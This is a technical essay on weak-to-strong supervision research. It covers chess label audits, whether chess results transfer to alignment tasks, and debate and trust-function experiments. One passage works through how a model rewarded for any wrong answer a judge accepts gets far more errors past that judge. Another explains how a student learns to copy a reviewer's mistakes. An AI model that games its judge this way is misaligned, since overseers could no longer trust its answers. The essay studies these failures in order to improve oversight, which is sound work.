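| Audit | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper search | Labels that change with a larger search budget | Mistakes that a larger search repeats or introduces |
| Second engine of a different design | Labels on which the engines disagree | Mistakes that both engines make |
| Tablebase subset | Every wrong label in positions with up to seven pieces | Mistakes in larger positions |
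| Consistency checks | Evaluations that contradict each other | Errors that affect both evaluations equally |
| Credit for every equally good move | Incomplete labels | Good moves that the engine underrates |
| Results by label confidence | Conclusions that depend on doubtful labels | Mistakes the engine makes with high confidence |

A label that changes with a deeper search is unstable, but the new label isn't necessarily better. Disagreement between engines needs similar care. Guid and Bratko give evaluations of one position from a 1914 game by ten program versions, all searching to the same depth. The evaluations range from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns, so the programs disagree about which side is better, though all rate the position as nearly level. It makes sense to set a tolerance, such as 2 percentage points of winning chances, before looking at the students' results, and to count only differences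 above it. The same tolerance can be used to decide which moves are equally good.

If two engines give different best moves on 6 percent of positions that each have a single right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 6 percent. The disagreement doesn't show which engine is wrong, and the total could be much higher if they share mistakes.

Tablebases give a firmer limit on the rate of wrong labels, but only for small endgames. If the labels on 1,000 randomly chosen tablebase positions are all correct, the error rate in such positions is probably below 0.3 percent. The rate in middlegames could be quite different.

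An experimenter could combine the audits like this:

1. Separate the labels that a tablebase or a forced checkmate proves from those that rest on an engine's evaluation.
2. Analyze the unproved positions again with a much larger search budget and with a second engine. Run consistency checks on both engines.
3. Have the engines score every legal move, and credit all moves within the tolerance.
4. Examine every position where the supervisor, the student or the ceiling model disagrees with the label, plus a random sample of those where all three agree with it.
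5. Report all three accuracies and PGR separately for proved labels, labels on which the engines agree, and disputed labels.

The random sample in step 4 matters because the test marks an answer correct when the model and the label share the same mistake. Reviewing only the answers that the test marked wrong can also bias the result. In the earlier illustration, doing so would raise the ceiling model's score from 68 to 71.5 percent, although its true accuracy is 66.5 percent.

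A difference between the groups in step 5 may not come from label errors, since proved positions may also be easier or of a different type. In medicine, researchers can sometimes score the same questions with two sets of labels. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) did this for a student and a teacher model that detect abnormalities in knee scans. Each score is the chance that a model ranks an abnormal scan above a normal one. The teacher beat the student by 0.896 to 0.876 on experts' labels and by 0.879 to 0.863 on labels taken from written reports. The order was the same and the gap was slightly smaller on the report labels, as the simple error model predicts, but only 58 cases had expert labels.

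Label errors that remain after the audits limit the precision of PGR. If a share e of the labels is wrong, a model's true accuracy can differ from its measured accuracy by up to e in either direction. Suppose three models have measured accuracies of 40, 55 and 70 percent, and up to 2 percent of the labels may be wrong. If nothing is known about which models share the errors, the true PGR could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.63.

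## Whether results from games and solvers carry over to alignment tasks

A supervision method that works on chess, even when scored against a flawless answer key, might still fail on the questions that matter for alignment, such as whether a program is safe to run or whether a model's answer is honest. Chess experiments usually have three features that those questions can lack:

- Written rules fix the right answer to every question, which makes chess a closed-rule domain.
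- The right answer does not depend on anyone's values.
- Nobody involved gains by misleading the judge.

SAT problems also have all three. A question about how real air behaves lacks the first, because a simulator's equations may be wrong, but it usually has the other two.

### How each feature could change a result

In a game with fixed rules, a student model can work out answers without relying on its supervisor. If a weak supervisor's label recommends a move that loses the queen, a student that can look two moves ahead has reason to reject it. A student that judges whether programs are safe has no complete list of what counts as unsafe, so it depends more on its labels. Weak supervision could therefore look better in chess than it would on tasks without fixed rules. This advantage is probably small for a language model that names a move without searching, because knowing the rules helps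 little if the model never works out their consequences.

When the answer depends on values, the student also has to learn from the labels which standard to apply. A few chess positions are enough to show that the task is to find the best move. But if the task is to reject harmful answers, one labeler may accept blunt medical advice that another would reject, and the student can learn which advice to reject only from the labels. A student that disagrees with a label may have corrected a mistake or replaced the labeler's standard with its own. In chess, researchers can usually distinguish the two by checking with an engine, so chess tests may make a method that encourages students to disagree with their supervisors look safer than it is.

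Supervision could also be easier on tasks that involve values, in which case chess results would be too pessimistic. A weak player can be wrong about nearly every hard position, but people are rarely that wrong about what they want. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about honesty and harm, so weak labels may bring out those concepts more easily than they bring out chess skill.

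If a model has an incentive to mislead the judge, the judge sees different mistakes. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of wrong answers. If a model makes mistakes without regard to the judge, one in ten gets through. If training lets the model try ten different wrong answers to a question and rewards any that the judge accepts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, assuming the judge's misses are independent. Testing the judge only on honest mistakes would make it look much more reliable than it is.

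Experimenters can restore this incentive in a game by adding dishonest advisers, as Deception Chess did. The habits of human judges are harder to reproduce when a small network replaces them. In two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people judged answers from a model they knew was usually but not always right. Neither of the simple aids tested gave an overall advantage. In one experiment, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

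### The case for testing in closed-rule domains

Although games and solvers differ from alignment tasks, closed-rule domains are almost the only ones where researchers can grade superhuman answers in large numbers. Researchers can also check forecasts against events, but they have to wait for the events to happen. New chess positions and random formulas also reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included simple science questions like those in one of their language datasets. A newly generated Boolean satisfiability (SAT) formula with 200 variables avoids this problem.

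One could also argue that a method that fails on tasks with clear answers is unlikely to work on tasks without them. This is reasonable for methods meant to work on any task, such as taking a vote among supervisors or filtering out doubtful labels. For example, a filter that keeps a supervisor's most confident mistakes in chess may well keep confident mistakes in other tasks.

A method might rely on human concepts that chess lacks, in which case a poor chess result would not be evidence against it. For example, the method might involve asking the student whether a user who knew everything the student knows would feel misled by an answer. The student could draw on everything it has read about people to answer this, but the question has no counterpart in chess. A method can also fail in chess because the student knows too little chess, a problem that would not arise in software security if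 the student knew a great deal about that field.

### Language tasks, chess and preferences compared

Burns and colleagues ran the same basic experiment on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. The preference task is the closest of these to real alignment training, because developers use models trained on such data to reward chatbots. The results differed in almost every respect:

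| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Chatbot preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap recovered (PGR) with ordinary training | Often above 50 percent for the largest students | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40 percent across some small gaps | Roughly 10 percent, almost never above 20 |
| Effect of a larger student on PGR | Rises | Falls | No clear improvement |
| Effect of bootstrapping through intermediate models | Small gain | Clear gain, especially for larger students | None |
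| Best method | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Extra training on conversations |

The *confidence loss* adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

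For the preference task, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of chatbot conversations, including the badly rated replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. When they also used correct labels to choose when to stop training, which would not be possible in practice, PGR reached 30 to 40 percent.

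Bootstrapping worked best in chess, but it barely helped on language tasks and did nothing for preferences. Weak supervision also appeared to get worse as students grew in chess, but better in language tasks. This is strong evidence that neither the best method nor the trend in one domain can be assumed to hold in another.

The comparison is weaker evidence that closed rules caused the differences. The language tasks were yes-or-no questions, while in chess the student had to write a move. The labels treated as correct in the preference task were human judgments, so a PGR of 10 percent measures how well the student predicted the raters, who may disagree with one another. Results also varied a lot among the language datasets, with nearly full recovery on many and little benefit from the confidence loss on some.

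Weak supervision worked better on the language tasks than on chess, even though chess had the clearest rules. This suggests that fixed answers aren't what makes weak supervision look good. The models may have done better on the language tasks because they had read so much similar text.

### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues name two remaining differences between their experiments and supervising a superhuman model. They expect both to make their results too optimistic.

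"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses the term *imitation saliency* for one difference between its experiments and the supervision of future models. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 programs as safe or unsafe and gets 50 wrong by overlooking one kind of bug. The rule "is this program safe?" matches 950 of the labels, while "would this reviewer call it safe?" matches all 1,000. A model that can already predict the reviewer well could easily learn the second rule, and would then repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

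The students in these experiments had no comparable knowledge of their supervisors, because nothing in their pretraining required them to predict a small language model's mistakes. On language tasks, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This trend might reverse when people supervise superhuman models, with larger models copying more of the errors.

Ordinary chess experiments with a small network as supervisor have the same limitation, but experimenters can also use chess to study it. They could pretrain a student on millions of human games marked with the players' ratings, so that it learns which mistakes a player rated 1200 tends to make. They could then train it on labels from players at that level and compare it with a student that has never seen human games. If the first student copied more mistakes, the difference would show how much imitation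 saliency matters, at least in chess. Burns and colleagues suggest a related check outside chess, in which children of about eight or nine would supervise today's strongest models.

The other difference is *pretraining leakage*, meaning that the models' pretraining data already contained examples of people doing the test tasks well. It would contain no such examples for a superhuman skill. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage raises a model's scores even more when researchers prompt it with examples instead of training it.

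The AlexNet experiment is partial evidence that weak supervision can work without leakage. The students that outperformed AlexNet had learned only from unlabeled images before they were trained on AlexNet's labels. But people can easily recognize the categories used, so the experiment does not show that weak labels can draw out superhuman knowledge.

Networks trained by self-play, such as Leela's, avoid leakage even when they play at a superhuman level, but the GPT-4 models had human chess games in their pretraining data, so choosing a closed-rule domain does not by itself remove leakage.

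### Moving a trust function to another kind of task

A component trained in one domain may also fail in another, even when the training method works in several domains. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this with their trust functions, small networks that use a supervisor's internal state to predict whether its answer is right.

A trust function trained on one set of multiple-choice questions scored a right answer above a wrong one 92 percent of the time on average across five other sets. One trained on chess puzzles did so only 56 percent of the time on those five sets, where guessing would give 50 percent. A third, intended to be general, was trained on about a million examples of a model predicting the next piece of text, but it was unreliable both on that task and on multiple-choice questions.

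Transfer between sets of multiple-choice questions was also uneven. With the Qwen3 supervisor, the figure was above 99 percent on three sets of science questions, 85 percent on a fourth, and 76 percent on questions about social situations. With the OLMo2 supervisor, it was only 69 percent on the social questions. Of the five sets, the social questions are the closest to the judgments about people that alignment tasks involve, so the low figures are a bad sign, although they could be due to something else unusual about that one dataset.

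Training a new trust function for each kind of task worked well for general knowledge, mathematics and chess, so the approach carries over among tasks with known answers. But where nobody can answer the questions, the experimenter would have to rely on a trust function trained on other tasks, and that kind of transfer failed.

### Debate across domains

Researchers have tested debate on more kinds of task than most other supervision methods. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used nine tasks of 128 questions each, on subjects including mathematics, logic, science and images. Two copies of a strong model argued for opposite answers, and a model of equal or lower ability chose between them.

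The researchers used two baselines. In consultancy, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In direct answering, the judge saw only the question and the two options. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time can do as much harm as good.

Debate clearly beat direct answering only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Even then, most judges would have done better by reading the article themselves. On text questions where everyone had the same information, debate made GPT-3.5 a slightly more accurate judge, made no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, also did better without debate.

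Much of the benefit of debate in the reading tasks may have come from debaters quoting relevant passages from a document the judge could not see. Quoting does not help a chess judge, who sees the whole board but cannot work out what follows from the position. Results from the reading tasks could therefore be misleading about how well debate works in chess.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it believed. Judges were much more likely to notice that the answer was wrong in a debate than in consultancy, but they did slightly worse in a debate when it was right. Catching wrong answers may matter more for training, because rewarding them would reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

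Elasky and colleagues later found a similar pattern on code and logic puzzles. In the three model pairings where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. They describe transfer to fuzzier subjects as a hypothesis that needs more work.

A debate result may not carry over from one kind of judge to another, even on the same questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the true statement 41 percent of the time before reading a debate and 58 percent afterward. The accuracy of a separate group that questioned a single consultant went from 51 to 49 percent. Among AI judges that gave their own opinions, GPT-5.2 improved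 from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

The human result is encouraging but less secure than it first appears. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. If those were the group sizes, the final difference of about 9 percentage points between the groups has a standard error of nearly 8, and the debate group's final score is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the group started below chance, so debate may mainly have weakened mistaken beliefs.

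### Automatic scores and work graded by hand

In a related warning from AI capabilities research, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, which creates a gap between scores and performance on real work. Their organization, Epoch AI, tested models on its own work, such as research planning and graphic design, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff.

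In October 2026, the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65 percent on this hand-graded work. They were also close on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, at 164 and 166. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that their successors roughly tied on the index, but that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the hand-graded work. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

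Model rankings can also differ between two domains with automatic scoring. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

These comparisons rank models rather than supervision methods, and the hand-graded tasks come from a single organization. They still show that models can nearly tie on easily scored tasks and differ greatly on others. Two supervision methods that do equally well on chess could differ just as much when experts judge whether the resulting models are honest.

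### A direct test

Researchers could measure how well closed-rule domains predict alignment tasks by ranking the same methods in both:

1. Choose several supervision methods and fix their settings in advance.
2. Apply them in several oracle domains, such as chess, SAT and fluid simulation, and rank them by the accuracy of the students they produce.
3. Apply them to alignment tasks that experts can label but the supervisor cannot, such as finding a hidden flaw in a program or a misleading claim in an answer. Rank them again.
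4. Measure how well the rankings agree.

One measure is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of methods in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / total pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no overall agreement, and −1 means opposite rankings.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues' results can illustrate the calculation, because they used the same four ways of choosing weak labels in mathematics and chess. These are the scores of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 student:

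| How the experimenters chose labels | Mathematics (percent) | Rank | Chess (percent) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust function | 22.0 | 1 | 35.4 | 2 |
| Probability the supervisor gave its answer | 20.7 | 2 | 36.9 | 1 |
| At random | 19.6 | 3 | 27.0 | 4 |
| Confidence the supervisor stated in words | 18.7 | 4 | 31.8 | 3 |

Four methods make six pairs. Four pairs are in the same order in both subjects and two are reversed, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. This is very little evidence of agreement, because a random order would match at least this well 9 times in 24. Even a perfect match would occur by chance once in 24 times, so a real test would need more methods or many more tasks.

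For the eight-billion-parameter student, τ is also 0.33, but different pairs of methods switch order between chess and mathematics. Three of its four mathematics scores lie between 25.6 and 26.0 percent, so their order could easily be noise. Experimenters should also report how much accuracy they would lose in mathematics by choosing the method that won in chess. For the smaller student, that method scores 20.7 percent in mathematics, 1.3 points below the best. For the larger student, the trust function scores highest in both subjects, so choosing it loses no accuracy.

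The example cannot show whether chess results predict results on alignment tasks, since mathematics problems also have checkable answers. The two experiments also used different supervisors and different kinds of training. In a proper test, it would help to compare how methods rank on several alignment tasks as well as on chess. If the alignment rankings agree with each other no better than they agree with the chess ranking, then rankings vary from task to task in general, and chess is no worse a guide than another alignment task.

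It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test. Burns and colleagues came close by testing several methods on three kinds of task, but they did not report how well the rankings of methods agreed across tasks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compares four oversight games, including debate and a game about hidden flaws in code. Each game has its own task and its own form of oversight, so either could explain a difference in results between two games.

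Existing datasets could supply some of the expert labels. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, which experts checked or marked for errors. The study tested models as critics but did not compare supervision methods. The models' relative performance varied by subject. For example, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini swapped places between programming and science.

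One part of the dataset contains arguments that correctly say whether a program works but give a faulty explanation. A list of best moves cannot test whether a model notices this kind of fault. The best model identified the fault in 40 percent of these arguments, compared with 77 percent in a broader set of flawed arguments about programs. The human experts' explanations matched the reference answers 26 percent of the time, so some of these questions may not have one clear answer.

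Most of the questions in *FindTheFlaws* are about facts or reasoning. To cover values, an experimenter would have to add questions about harm or honesty, have several experts label each one, and report how often the experts disagree. A supervision method's ranking on those questions could depend on whose labels the experimenter uses, which cannot happen with a tablebase.
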